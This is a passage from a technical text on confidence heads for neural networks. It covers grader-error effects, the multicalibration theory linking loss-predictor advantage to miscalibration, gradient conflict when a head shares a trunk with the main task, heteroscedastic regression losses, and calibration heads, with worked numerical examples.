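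Grading errors do more harm when their rate depends on the type of question. For example, a string-matching program might wrongly reject 2% of correct answers to questions about names and 30% of correct answers to questions that ask for an explanation, and never accept a wrong answer. If the model is right 90% of the time on both types, the head will learn to give 0.88 to names and 0.63 to explanations. Reviewers will then receive too many explanations, and this ranking will score better on a test that uses the same grader. Correcting the problem requires estimating the grader's error rates separately for each type, using answers that people have graded.

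Image labels also contain errors, which matter more when the classifier makes few true mistakes. If 1% of the 45,000 CIFAR-100 training labels were wrong and the classifier predicted the true class for all of those images, 450 of its roughly 2,000 apparent mistakes would be correct answers, and the head would learn to give them low confidence.

In a case like the 1,000 answers above, people who can regrade only some of the answers would do best to start with those marked wrong. Checking those 276 would find 80 of the 84 grading errors. To find the other 4, people would have to check the 724 answers marked correct.

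## What a confidence head can know that the main output does not

A confidence head trained on many mistakes and accurate labels can still add nothing, because the main output's probabilities may already contain everything the head learns. Gollakota and colleagues worked out when a second model can improve on those probabilities. Their theory covers tasks with two possible outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays a loan ($y=1$) or defaults ($y=0$). The main output is $p$, the predicted probability that $y=1$.

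This number already implies an estimate of its own loss, which for cross-entropy is the entropy. Under squared loss, the network incurs $(1-p)^2$ if the borrower repays and $p^2$ if the borrower defaults. If $p$ is the true chance of repayment, the expected loss is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p),$$

which is 0.16 at $p=0.8$. Anyone who has $p$ can compute this implied loss without training anything, so it is the baseline for a second model.

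That second model is a loss predictor $f$, which estimates the loss $\ell$ on each input. Its advantage is the amount by which it reduces the mean squared error of the estimate, compared with the implied loss $L(p)$:

$$\mathrm{adv}(f)=\mathbb E\bigl[(\ell-L(p))^2\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[(\ell-f)^2\bigr].$$

How large the advantage can be depends on what the loss predictor receives as input. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

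- A prediction-only loss predictor receives $p$ and nothing else. It can gain only if $p$ is miscalibrated on average. For example, if borrowers with $p=0.8$ repay 70% of the time, their real average loss is 0.22, and the loss predictor can learn to output 0.22 instead of 0.16. Ordinary recalibration, which would change 0.8 to 0.7, removes this gain.
- An input-aware loss predictor also receives the input, so it can give different estimates for two borrowers with the same $p$.
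- A representation-aware loss predictor also receives a representation of the input. This can be internal, like the trunk's, or external, like the features that another network computes.

A confidence head attached to the trunk uses an internal representation that the trunk computes from the input. This representation can't contain information that the input lacks, but it can make that information much easier for a small head to use.

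### Two groups with the same prediction

Suppose half the borrowers are salaried and half are self-employed, and the network gives each of them a repayment probability of $p=0.8$. Salaried borrowers repay 95% of the time and self-employed borrowers 65%. The overall rate is 80%, so the network is perfectly calibrated on average.

| | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Main output $p$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
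| True repayment rate | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Implied loss | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Real average loss | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Implied loss after correcting $p$ | 0.0475 | 0.2275 |
| Real average loss after correcting $p$ | 0.0475 | 0.2275 |

The actual average loss is $0.95\times0.04+0.05\times0.64=0.07$ for salaried borrowers and $0.65\times0.04+0.35\times0.64=0.25$ for self-employed borrowers. A prediction-only loss predictor gains nothing here, because the average loss at $p=0.8$ equals the implied loss of 0.16. A head that distinguishes the groups outputs 0.07 and 0.25. Each differs from the implied loss by 0.09, so the head's advantage in mean squared error is $0.09^2=0.0081$. The implied loss has a mean squared error of 0.0576, so the head removes about 14% of the error. The remaining error is due to chance, since nothing in this example distinguishes the borrowers within a group.

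An engineer who discovers the two groups can instead correct the main output to 0.95 in one group and 0.65 in the other. The implied loss then equals the real loss in both groups, so the head can no longer predict the loss better than the main output does. The correction also lowers the main output's Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375.

However, the network still predicts repayment for every borrower after the correction, so its accuracy stays at 80%. The correction improves how well the network's confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones, raising the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.73. A bank that can review only half of the applications now has a reason to review those from self-employed borrowers.

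### Why a gain exposes a miscalibrated group

The network in this example is calibrated but not multicalibrated, since its scores match the frequencies overall but not within every group. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a similar case in medicine, where predictions are miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, but the group is so small that it hardly affects the overall calibration error.

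To measure such failures, one multiplies the residual $y-p$ by a weight $c$, which can depend on anything the loss predictor receives, and takes the average. With a weight of 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the average is zero if $p$ is right on average for that group. The multicalibration error, MCE, is the largest absolute value of this average over a whole family $C$ of weights:

$$\mathrm{MCE}(C)=\max_{c\in C}\bigl|\,\mathbb E[(y-p)\,c]\,\bigr|.$$

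The theorem of Gollakota and colleagues ties this error to the advantage. Let $F$ be a family of loss predictors, and let $D(p)=\ell(1,p)-\ell(0,p)$ be the difference between the losses for the two outcomes. Each loss predictor $f$ in $F$ defines a weight, $(f-L(p))\,D(p)$, and $C$ is the family of these weights. Then

$$\tfrac12\max_{f\in F}\mathrm{adv}(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{MCE}(C)\;\le\;\sqrt{\max_{f\in F'}\mathrm{adv}(f)},$$

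where $F'$ is $F$ with some additional loss predictors, namely mixtures of the implied loss and members of $F$.

The proof rests on one identity. Because $y$ is either 0 or 1, the difference between the actual and the implied loss is the residual times a known factor:

$$\ell(y,p)-L(p)=(y-p)\,D(p).$$

For squared loss, $D(p)=1-2p$, which is $-0.6$ at $p=0.8$. The average residual for salaried borrowers is 0.15, so their real loss differs from the implied loss by $0.15\times(-0.6)=-0.09$, as in the table. Now write $\delta=f-L(p)$ for the adjustment that the loss predictor makes to the implied loss. Expanding the squares in the definition of the advantage gives

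$$\mathrm{adv}(f)=2\,\mathbb E[(y-p)\,D(p)\,\delta]-\mathbb E[\delta^2].$$

Because $\mathbb E[\delta^2]$ is never negative, $\mathbb E[(y-p)D(p)\delta]$ must be at least half of the advantage. This expectation is the average of the residual $y-p$ weighted by $D(p)\delta$, and it would be zero if the main output were multicalibrated. A loss predictor with a positive advantage therefore shows that the main output is not multicalibrated, as well as where it is wrong and in which direction.

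Suppose an audit finds a failure, meaning an adjustment $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1 for which $\mathbb E[(y-p)D(p)\delta]=\alpha>0$. Then the loss predictor $L(p)+\alpha\delta$ has an advantage of $2\alpha^2-\alpha^2\,\mathbb E[\delta^2]$, which is at least $\alpha^2$. For the borrowers, an audit that finds only the direction of the error would set $\delta=-1$ for the salaried and $\delta=1$ for the self-employed. This gives $\alpha=0.09$, and the loss predictor outputs 0.07 for the salaried and 0.25 for the self-employed, which are the best possible values.

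Gollakota and colleagues conclude that training a useful loss predictor is in effect as hard as auditing the main output for multicalibration. But the two bounds are far apart when the numbers are small. An advantage of 0.0001 is compatible with a multicalibration error of 0.01, so an advantage that looks negligible can accompany group errors that matter to users.

### Consequences for a network with two outputs

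When the main output and the head use the same representation, the theorem implies that at the end of training, either the head does little better than the implied loss or the main output could be improved using information the trunk already provides.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes a mechanical way to make this improvement. A loop searches all combinations of a group and a score level for the one with the largest squared gap between score and accuracy, weighted by that combination's share of the inputs. It replaces the score there with the observed accuracy, then searches again. Each correction reduces the Brier score by the weighted squared gap. For the borrowers, two corrections of $0.5\times0.15^2=0.01125$ each reduce the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375.

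A head is still a practical way to add the missing correction when the engineer can't retrain the main network, or when that network's last layer is too simple to represent a group that a head with hidden layers can find. For example, ConfidNet's frozen classifier was badly calibrated on CIFAR-100, so a head could improve on its confidence even without any new information about the image. Comparing a head with an uncorrected main output therefore can't show that the head has found something the main output could not have expressed. The comparison should include a main output recalibrated on the same held-out data, preferably within groups.

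Another limit of the theorem is that a loss predictor cannot detect errors in $p$ where $D(p)$ is zero. Under squared loss this happens at $p=0.5$, where the loss is 0.25 whether or not the borrower repays. Suppose two equal groups both receive $p=0.5$ but repay at rates of 0.9 and 0.1. Correcting the main output would reduce its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09, but no loss predictor can gain anything, because the loss never varies. The same is true of cross-entropy, where the loss at $p=0.5$ is 0.69 for either outcome. Close to one half, a gain is possible but small. At $p=0.55$, for example, it is 1% of the squared error in $p$.

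A head trained on correct/wrong labels avoids the problem, because $D(p)$ is then always $-1$ or 1. If the network treats $p=0.5$ as a prediction of repayment, it is right 90% of the time in one group and 10% in the other, and the head can learn this. In the earlier example with $p=0.8$, the head would estimate the chance of a correct answer as 0.95 in one group and 0.65 in the other. Its advantage would be $0.15^2=0.0225$, which equals the reduction in the Brier score from correcting $p$.

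### Tests on tables and images

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two public tables of bank customers, one recording who defaulted on credit card payments and the other who accepted a marketing offer. They trained six kinds of base model to predict these outcomes and four kinds of loss predictor to estimate the base models' losses. Loss predictors tended to gain more on base models with a higher multicalibration error. The theorem's bounds are too wide to guarantee this correlation. But both tasks have only two outcomes and use tabular data, so the results are weak evidence of how much room for improvement a large image or language network leaves.

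Rabanser and Papernot ran a related test on images. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a small loss predictor, which received the 512 numbers in the network's penultimate layer. Its target was the correct/wrong label, and the baseline was one minus the top-class probability. They repeated this after every epoch (one pass through the training images) for four kinds of classifier:

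- the ordinary network with its softmax response,
- the same network with temperature scaling,
- a network with self-adaptive training, which adjusts uncertain labels during training,
- a deep ensemble, which averages five separately trained networks.

On CIFAR-100, the loss predictor's advantage grew considerably during training for the ordinary network, with or without temperature scaling. It hardly changed for self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On StanfordCars, which has photographs of 196 types of car, it grew even more for the ordinary network and somewhat for self-adaptive training, but again not for the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 it stayed about the same for all four.

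The growth under temperature scaling is the most informative result. Temperature scaling corrects a network's average overconfidence, so the loss predictor was probably detecting differences in error between images with similar top-class probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot plot the change in advantage since the first epoch, so the flat curves show only that the advantage stayed about the same, not that it was zero. Their conclusion that the confidence scores on CIFAR-10 already contain most of the available ranking information may be right, but these curves do not establish it.

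### The distance to an ideal ranking

Rabanser and Papernot use the theorem to explain part of the shortfall between a real selective classifier, which answers only when its score is high enough, and one with a perfect ordering. If the network has accuracy $a$ on all inputs, then the ideal accuracy at coverage $c$ is 1 as long as $c\le a$, and $a/c$ beyond that. They call the shortfall the selective classification gap:

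$$\Delta(c)=\min\Bigl(1,\frac{a}{c}\Bigr)-\mathrm{acc}_c,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_c$ is the accuracy among accepted answers. Averaged over all coverages, the gap equals the AURC of the score minus the AURC of a perfect ranking. For score B in the earlier example of a thousand answers, this is $0.057-0.021=0.036$.

A better head can close only part of the gap. Suppose the bank accepts the network's prediction for half of the borrowers. With $p=0.8$ for everyone, it has to choose them at random, and 80% of the accepted predictions are correct. An ideal choice would include only correct predictions, so the gap is 20 percentage points. After the correction, the bank accepts the predictions for the salaried borrowers, and 95% are correct. The ranking error accounted for 15 of the 20 points. The other 5 remain because some salaried borrowers default and the data can't be used to identify them in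 advance.

Rabanser and Papernot write that a model is near the ideal when no auxiliary predictor can outperform its own confidence scores. The corrected network is a counterexample, because it is 5 points short of the ideal even though no loss predictor can improve on it. Their theorem constrains only the ranking term, which it bounds by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{adv}^\star}$ at every coverage, where $\mathrm{adv}^\star$ is the largest advantage in the family of loss predictors. The proof omits a division by the coverage, and including it would make the bound ten times weaker at a coverage of 10%. The proof also assumes that the family of weights is rich enough to pick out the answers that the best possible ranking would accept. If a small head gives no improvement, a larger head or one with better inputs still might.

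Their claim that recalibration does little to reduce the ranking error is better supported. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of three network designs but left the gap almost unchanged, while deep ensembles reduced the gap the most. Rabanser and Papernot also measured the gap for Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It averaged 0.107 on all questions, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. They attribute the difference to noise that no method can remove. However, they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed, so the noisiest quarter probably also includes questions that are merely difficult for models. A better confidence score might therefore close some of the gap there.

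### Information that only the head receives

If the head receives information that the main output does not, the head's gain no longer implies that training the main output further would help. The theorem still applies because the extra information counts as an external representation, but correcting the main output now requires giving it the same information.

Fedorova and colleagues estimated whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, were correct. Their initial scores did not use the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. They then had another language model answer questions about each chain of thought, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim, and used its responses to define groups.

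On MMLU questions about computer security, answers that scored between 70% and 80% after calibration by topic had a mean score of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%, so the scores looked well calibrated. But only 50.0% of these answers were correct when the chain of thought had considered several plausible options, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The two groups had almost the same mean score, 75.6% and 76.4%. By the formula for squared loss, a head with access to this difference in the chain of thought would have an advantage of about 0.010, slightly more than in the loan example. The percentages imply a sample of only 87 answers, so the true difference in accuracy could be considerably smaller.

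The overall results do not depend on that one sample. Adding the chain-of-thought groups to the topic groups reduced the Brier score on all four question sets, by between 4.5% and 15.0%. On MMLU, it fell from 0.127 to 0.112. The chain-of-thought groups alone did better than the topic groups alone on three of the sets, but worse on PopQA, a set of factual questions, where their Brier score was 0.125 compared with 0.114.

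In some tasks, the main output provides no confidence estimate to compare with the head's. For example, a network that returns the outline of an object or the position of a joint may not output a probability that implies how accurate its answer will be. A confidence head can then be useful even if the main output is as good as it can be.

### Other losses, more classes and generated text

Losses that are lowest on average at the true probability, such as squared loss and cross-entropy, are called proper. Gollakota and colleagues also extend their result to losses that are not proper. The identity behind the proof holds for any loss on two outcomes, as long as $L(p)$ is the expected loss if $p$ were the true probability. So a gain still shows that a group is miscalibrated, but correcting $p$ may no longer reduce the loss. Under absolute error, $|y-p|$, correcting the prediction for the self-employed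 borrowers from 0.8 to 0.65 would raise their average loss from 0.41 to 0.455.

Rabanser and Papernot suggest handling more than two classes by treating each class in turn as a two-outcome problem. When there are only two outcomes, you can fix a group of answers that are mostly wrong by reversing them, but with 100 classes, an answer that is right 30% of the time may still be the best one available. A head that detects such answers can't make the main output more accurate, but it helps the user decide what to review.

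For generated text, the closest result is a theorem in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025). They group the texts a language model might produce by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the total probability of its most likely meaning. They prove that this confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when the model's cross-entropy loss cannot be reduced by raising or lowering the probability of every text with the top meaning, by an amount that depends only on the confidence.

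If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of its top answers to those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, to have made such improvements if they are easy for the model to learn. They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Models that had only been through pretraining were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Models with further training to follow instructions were often overconfident, and chain-of-thought reasoning made models poorly calibrated on mathematics problems.

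The adjustments depend only on the confidence, so this form of calibration rules out gains from a head whose only input is the prediction. A head that also takes the question or the trunk's activations as input could still find groups of questions on which the model is overconfident. The theorem also doesn't cover predicting the loss on individual inputs, so there is no full counterpart to the two-outcome result.

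In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compare a model's implied loss over whole passages, which is the entropy of the text it generates, with its real loss, which is its cross-entropy on human text. Earlier work had found that the entropy per step rises as the generated text gets longer. Cao and colleagues found that the mismatch between the two losses accumulated at a similar rate in large and small models, across a range of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The usual remedy, excluding unlikely words during generation, increases the loss on human text. They prove that a model's entropy could be reduced without increasing that loss if one could train a second model to predict the future entropy of a text.

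## Sharing a trunk with the main task

A confidence head can only use the information its trunk provides, so an engineer may want the head's training to improve the trunk too. But the main output depends on the same trunk, so this training can also change the model's answers. There are four common arrangements.

With a frozen trunk, the engineer trains the main network first, then fixes it and trains only the head. With joint training, a single run trains everything, and both losses update the trunk. A stop-gradient also allows a single run, but only the main loss updates the trunk, because the trunk's output is held constant when computing the confidence loss's gradients. In the fourth arrangement, the head gets its own copy of the trained trunk, and the confidence loss updates the copy without changing the original.

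| Arrangement | What the confidence loss updates | Cost | Can the main output change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen trunk | the head | a second training stage, usually short | no |
| Joint training | the head and the shared trunk | choosing the weight of the confidence loss, and a risk to accuracy | yes |
| Stop-gradient | the head | the head has to follow a trunk that is still changing | no |
| Own copy | the head and the copy | about twice the computation for each answer | no |

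SelectiveNet and the hint method use joint training, since their confidence outputs are part of the main loss.

A frozen trunk makes experiments on the head much faster, because the engineer can compute the representations once and store them. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) did this in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* for a large vision transformer, an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Training the head for seven passes through ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, took 2 hours and 26 minutes on one graphics processor. Running every image through the trunk on each pass, as is usual, would have taken 18 days.

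### When the two gradients conflict

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, and training moves the parameters a small step against it. Let $g$ be the gradient of the main loss with respect to the trunk's parameters $\theta$, let $h$ be the gradient of the confidence loss, and let $\lambda$ be the weight of the confidence loss. With step size $\eta$, joint training changes the trunk by

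$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,(g+\lambda h).$$

To first order, this step reduces the main loss by

$$\eta\; g\cdot(g+\lambda h)=\eta\,\bigl(\lVert g\rVert^2+\lambda\, g\cdot h\bigr).$$

The confidence loss therefore speeds up progress on the main task when the inner product $g\cdot h$ is positive and slows it when the inner product is negative.

Suppose the trunk has two parameters, with $g=(1,0)$ and $h=(-0.6,\,0.8)$, so the inner product is $-0.6$. With $\lambda=1$, the trunk moves against $(0.4,\,0.8)$, and progress on the main task falls from 1 to 0.4 in units of $\eta$. The table shows other values of $\lambda$. Its last column shows how much the trunk's movement alone reduces the confidence loss.

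| $\lambda$ | Combined gradient | Progress on the main loss | Progress on the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (−0.2, 1.6) | −0.2 | 1.4 |

Above $\lambda=5/3$, the step makes the main task worse. In the first row, the stop-gradient case, the main task makes full progress, but the trunk's movement raises the confidence loss, which the head has to offset by updating its own parameters.

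Conflict can get worse late in training because $g$ shrinks as the network learns the main task, while $h$ may stay large. If $g$ has shrunk to $(0.1,\,0)$ and $h$ is unchanged, then at $\lambda=1$ the progress on the main loss is $0.01-0.06=-0.05$. The update now undoes some earlier learning, even though the same $\lambda$ was acceptable at the start.

This calculation describes one small step of plain gradient descent. Many networks use the optimizer Adam, which scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so a confidence gradient at right angles to $g$ can still affect the main task's progress. The calculation also covers only the training loss, and a head that slows the fit to the training labels could reduce overfitting and make the network more accurate on new inputs.

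Kirchhof and colleagues observed such a conflict in a vision transformer with a head that predicted the classification loss. When both outputs were trained jointly on ImageNet, their gradients opposed each other and the shared trunk deteriorated. The existing implementation limited the deterioration by stopping training early, around the twelfth epoch. After they added a stop-gradient, both outputs trained stably to the end.

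They then tested an improved version of the method on photographs of birds, cars and products that the network had not trained on. The share of images whose nearest neighbour in the trunk's representation was from the same class rose by 0.065, with a spread of 0.012 across five training runs. The AUROC of the head's score for identifying images with a wrong neighbour rose by 0.021, with a spread of 0.030.

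The first gain is clear, but the stop-gradient is not the only possible cause. The improved version also replaced squared error with a ranking loss, dropped early stopping and froze the pretrained trunk, which the old version had trained further. Freezing the trunk may account for some of the gain. The second gain is smaller than its spread. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, states that the stop-gradient improved both outputs, but these figures support this only for the main output. They also provide no evidence about calibration, because a head trained with a ranking loss does not output probabilities.

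### A second path through the target

The confidence loss can also reach the main network through the head's target. Suppose the head outputs a prediction $u$ of the main loss $\ell$ and trains with squared error, $(u-\ell)^2$. Since $\ell$ depends on the network's parameters too, the gradient of the squared error has two parts:

$$\nabla (u-\ell)^2=2(u-\ell)\,(\nabla u-\nabla \ell).$$

The first part improves the prediction. The second changes the main output so that its loss comes closer to the prediction. Adding the main gradient $\nabla\ell$, with $\lambda=1$, gives

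$$\bigl[1-2(u-\ell)\bigr]\nabla\ell+2(u-\ell)\,\nabla u.$$

If the real loss on an example is 0.2 and the head predicts 0.9, the factor in front of $\nabla\ell$ is $1-1.4=-0.4$, so this term pushes the main loss up even though the network is doing well on the example. If the real loss is 0.9 and the head predicts 0.2, the factor is 2.4 and the example gets extra weight. This path moves the network toward having the same loss on every input, which would make its loss perfectly predictable.

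The engineer can close this path by detaching the target, so that the training program treats $\ell$ as a constant when it computes the gradient of the confidence loss. A stop-gradient between the trunk and the head is not enough, because the path runs through the main output. Kirchhof and colleagues detached the target in both versions of their method, so this path does not explain the conflict they saw. The problem doesn't arise when the target is a correct/wrong label, which has no gradient to pass back, but it does arise when the target is the true-class probability and the classifier is still training.

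### What a frozen trunk leaves out

Freezing the trunk protects the main output, but it limits the head to information that the trunk retains from training on the main task. Suppose a trunk produces the same representation for sharp and slightly blurred photographs of cats. The classifier is right on 95% of the sharp ones and 65% of the blurred ones, and both kinds are equally common. Any head on this trunk must give both kinds the same score, and the calibrated score is 0.80. If the head had its own copy of the trunk, that copy could be trained to register blur, and the head could then output 0.95 for sharp photographs and 0.65 for blurred ones.

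Cross-entropy training gives a classifier some incentive to represent blur, since it could then lower its probabilities on blurred images. That incentive is weak once the classifier gets nearly all its training images right, so how much of this information a trunk keeps has to be measured. Alves and Vermeersch used a linear head on their frozen language model so that they could attribute the head's performance to the model's representation rather than to the head itself.

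Corbière and colleagues compared a frozen trunk with a separate copy of it in ConfidNet. They first trained the confidence head on the frozen trunk, then trained the head and the copy together at a lower learning rate. They turned dropout off in this second stage to keep the copy from drifting too far from the original. When they left dropout on, the second stage did not help.

On CIFAR-100, the area under the precision–recall curve for mistakes rose from 71.3% with the frozen trunk to 73.6% with the copy. On MNIST, with the small convolutional network, it rose from 44.5% to 45.5%. The softmax response reached only 36.1% on MNIST, but on CIFAR-100 it matched the frozen trunk at 71.3%, so the entire gain over it there came with the copy. Corbière and colleagues' statement that the frozen head alone already improves significantly on the baselines therefore fits the MNIST result but not the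 CIFAR-100 one. The copy's extra point on MNIST may be chance, because results there varied by 3.8 points between runs, compared with 0.6 on CIFAR-100.

The gain from copying the trunk could come from the added adjustable parameters or from access to new information. But making the head deeper did not help, which suggests that the frozen representation was the limit. The copy requires a second pass through a full-sized trunk for every image. A user could run an ensemble of two classifiers with that much computation, but Corbière and colleagues report that ConfidNet detected mistakes better than such an ensemble. For image segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, they left out the copy because it needed too much memory.

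They did not test joint training, because they wanted to add a confidence output to a classifier without changing the classifier. Their comparison therefore can't show whether a shared trunk could have kept the same information without extra computation at inference.

### Predicting a value and its variance

Joint training has a longer history in regression, where the main output is a number such as a distance. Here the second output often estimates a variance, the expected squared error of the main output. The network assumes that the true value $y$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, the main output, and variance $\sigma^2$, and it minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

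$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a fixed error, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the squared error, so the variance output learns how large the errors tend to be. The trouble lies in what the main output learns. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2},$$

which is the ordinary error divided by the predicted variance. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, show that this makes the network neglect hard examples.

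If a network has an error of 0.1 on an easy example and 1 on a hard one, the gradients under squared error alone have sizes 0.1 and 1, so the hard example has ten times as much influence. If the variance output has learned both squared errors, 0.01 and 1, the gradients under the NLL have sizes $0.1/0.01=10$ and $1/1=1$, so the easy example has ten times as much influence. As the easy example's error shrinks further, its weight grows, while the hard example keeps its high variance and the network hardly learns from it.

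This weighting is right if the hard example is noisy, because no amount of training could then improve the prediction. But the loss wrongly applies the same weighting to hard examples that the network hasn't learned yet. In one of Seitzer and colleagues' experiments, a network trained to predict the motion of a sliding object neglected the most important examples, in which objects interacted.

Their simplest demonstration uses a sine curve with a small, constant amount of noise. A network trained with squared error found the best fit within 100,000 updates. The same network trained with the NLL still had not fitted the whole curve after 10 million updates. The NLL's weighting had the same effect as sampling each point in the badly fitted region with a probability of about 0.00001, compared with 0.001 under uniform sampling.

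Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and puts a stop-gradient on this factor, so that it only changes the weight of the example. The gradient for the main output becomes

$$\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}.$$

At $\beta=0$ this is the ordinary NLL, and at $\beta=1$ the variance cancels and leaves the gradient of squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend $\beta=0.5$, which divides the error by the standard deviation. With that setting, both gradients in the example above would have size 1.

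The table gives the root mean squared error of the main output in four of their tests. The first two tests involve predicting motion, the third uses a small standard dataset named "energy", and the last involves predicting the distance of each pixel in photographs of rooms.

| Test | Squared error only | NLL | β-NLL, β = 0.5 | β-NLL, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding object | 0.0068 | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0074 |
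| Robot arm moving an object | 0.00103 | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00102 |
| Energy | 0.92 | 2.25 | 1.12 | 1.54 |
| Room depth | 0.378 | 0.385 | 0.379 | 0.385 |

β-NLL recovers most of the lost accuracy, but not always all of it. Across 12 small standard datasets, a network without a variance output was the most accurate, or statistically tied with the most accurate, on every one. With β-NLL at 0.5 this was true of seven, and with the NLL of five. The remedy can also make the variances worse. On room depth, the log-likelihood, which is higher for better predictions, fell from −4.5 with the NLL to −7.5 at $\beta=0.5$.

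Even at $\beta=1$, the variance output still sends its own gradient into the trunk. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, remove both influences. They train the main output with squared error and put stop-gradients around everything the variance output uses:

$$\tfrac12(y-\mu)^2-\log \mathcal N\bigl(y;\,[\mu],\,\sigma^2([z])\bigr).$$

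Here $z$ is the trunk's representation, $\mathcal N$ is the normal density, and square brackets mark a stop-gradient. The first term trains the trunk and the main output, and the second trains only the variance output.

Stirn and colleagues prove that the main output is then exactly as accurate as it would be without a variance output. The trunk and the main output get the same gradients as they would from squared error alone, so if the networks with and without a variance output start from the same parameters and use the same random numbers, every update to those shared parts is identical. An engineer can break this guarantee by accident. For example, many training programs shrink all gradients when their combined size exceeds a limit. If that combined size includes the variance output's gradient, the variance output affects the trunk's updates again.

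Two separate networks would protect the main output just as well. Stirn and colleagues object that the second network would have to relearn basic features such as edge detectors, and that the engineer would have to judge when the first network has finished training. They also report that their variances were better calibrated than those from the other methods they tested, though their proof covers only the main output. A stop-gradient still prevents the trunk from keeping information that only the variance output needs.

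A milder approach reduces the conflict without eliminating it. *Improving evidential deep learning via multi-task learning* (2021) studies networks that output a distribution over possible predictions and are trained on both squared error and a likelihood loss. It traces the conflict to the part of the likelihood gradient that estimates uncertainty, and conjectures that the conflict is greatest when this part raises the predicted uncertainty. Modifying the squared error in those cases reduced the measured conflict.

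### Training a classifier and its calibration together

*Annealing Double-Head* (Guo, Draper and De Iorio, 2022) gives a classifier a second output, which recalibrates the first while both are still training. This calibration head is a small network with one hidden layer that takes the main output's logits and returns a new probability for every class. It learns from examples held out from the main network's training, and takes one step for every $k$ steps of the main network. Its loss updates only its own parameters, which has the same effect as a stop-gradient.

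The annealing in the title refers to multiplying the logits by a factor while the head trains. The factor moves steadily to 1 over each pass through the data. If it starts above 1, the head trains on exaggerated logits and learns to give more moderate probabilities.

With ResNet-50, the ECE on CIFAR-100 was 10.5% after ordinary training, 6.3% after temperature scaling, 2.5% with the calibration head, and 1.0% with both the head and annealing. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 4.3%, 2.2%, 1.2%, and 0.5%. The head with annealing had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all 17 combinations of dataset and network. With $k=70$, the training overhead was 1.3%.

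The held-out examples explain part of this gain, since ordinary training has no such data. Temperature scaling is therefore the fairer comparison, but its results look suspiciously weak. In the 2017 tests, it left a 110-layer network with an ECE of only 1.26% on CIFAR-100. Networks can respond differently, but the 6.3% error remaining after temperature scaling here suggests that a better-fitted temperature might have closed some of the gap. Guo, Draper and De Iorio also did not train a version in which the calibration head's gradient reaches the trunk, so their results show that a separately updated head can calibrate well, but not that joint training would have done worse.

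Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, train the network and its calibrator together. They treat the two as players in a game in which one moves while anticipating the other's response. Both use ordinary cross-entropy, without a held-out set, and the only new setting is the calibrator's learning rate. Kalampalikis and colleagues report better calibration than existing methods with little added complexity, and they see a particular benefit in multi-task learning, where a separate calibrator for each task would multiply the work.

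A classifier can also express doubt through an extra class. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, add an "unknown" class to the main output. For a training image with true class $y$, let $p_y$ be the probability of that class and $p_u$ the probability of "unknown". The loss is

$$-(1-p_y)^\gamma\bigl[t\log p_y+b\,(1-t)\log p_u\bigr].$$

The factor in front is the focal loss's weight, which is small for easy images. The target $t$ starts at 1 and then follows a running average of the classifier's earlier values of $p_y$, so it stays lower for hard images. The penalty $b$ is the highest probability among the wrong classes minus $p_u$, or zero if that is negative. If a wrong class has probability 0.5 and "unknown" has 0.1, then $b=0.4$, and training raises the probability of "unknown". Since this class is part of the main output, all of its gradients pass through the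 trunk.

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues compare this single loss with two-phase methods, self-adaptive training and CCL-SC. Both switch to a different loss partway through training, and neither freezes any part of the network. CCL-SC also trains the network to group images of the same class. The table gives accuracy and ECE in percent, averaged over five runs. The last row is for a vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset.

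| Dataset and network | Socrates Loss | Self-adaptive training | CCL-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.3, ECE 3.5 | 66.1, ECE 12.2 | 72.4, ECE 11.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 77.4, ECE 2.9 | 75.4, ECE 8.6 | 77.9, ECE 10.4 |
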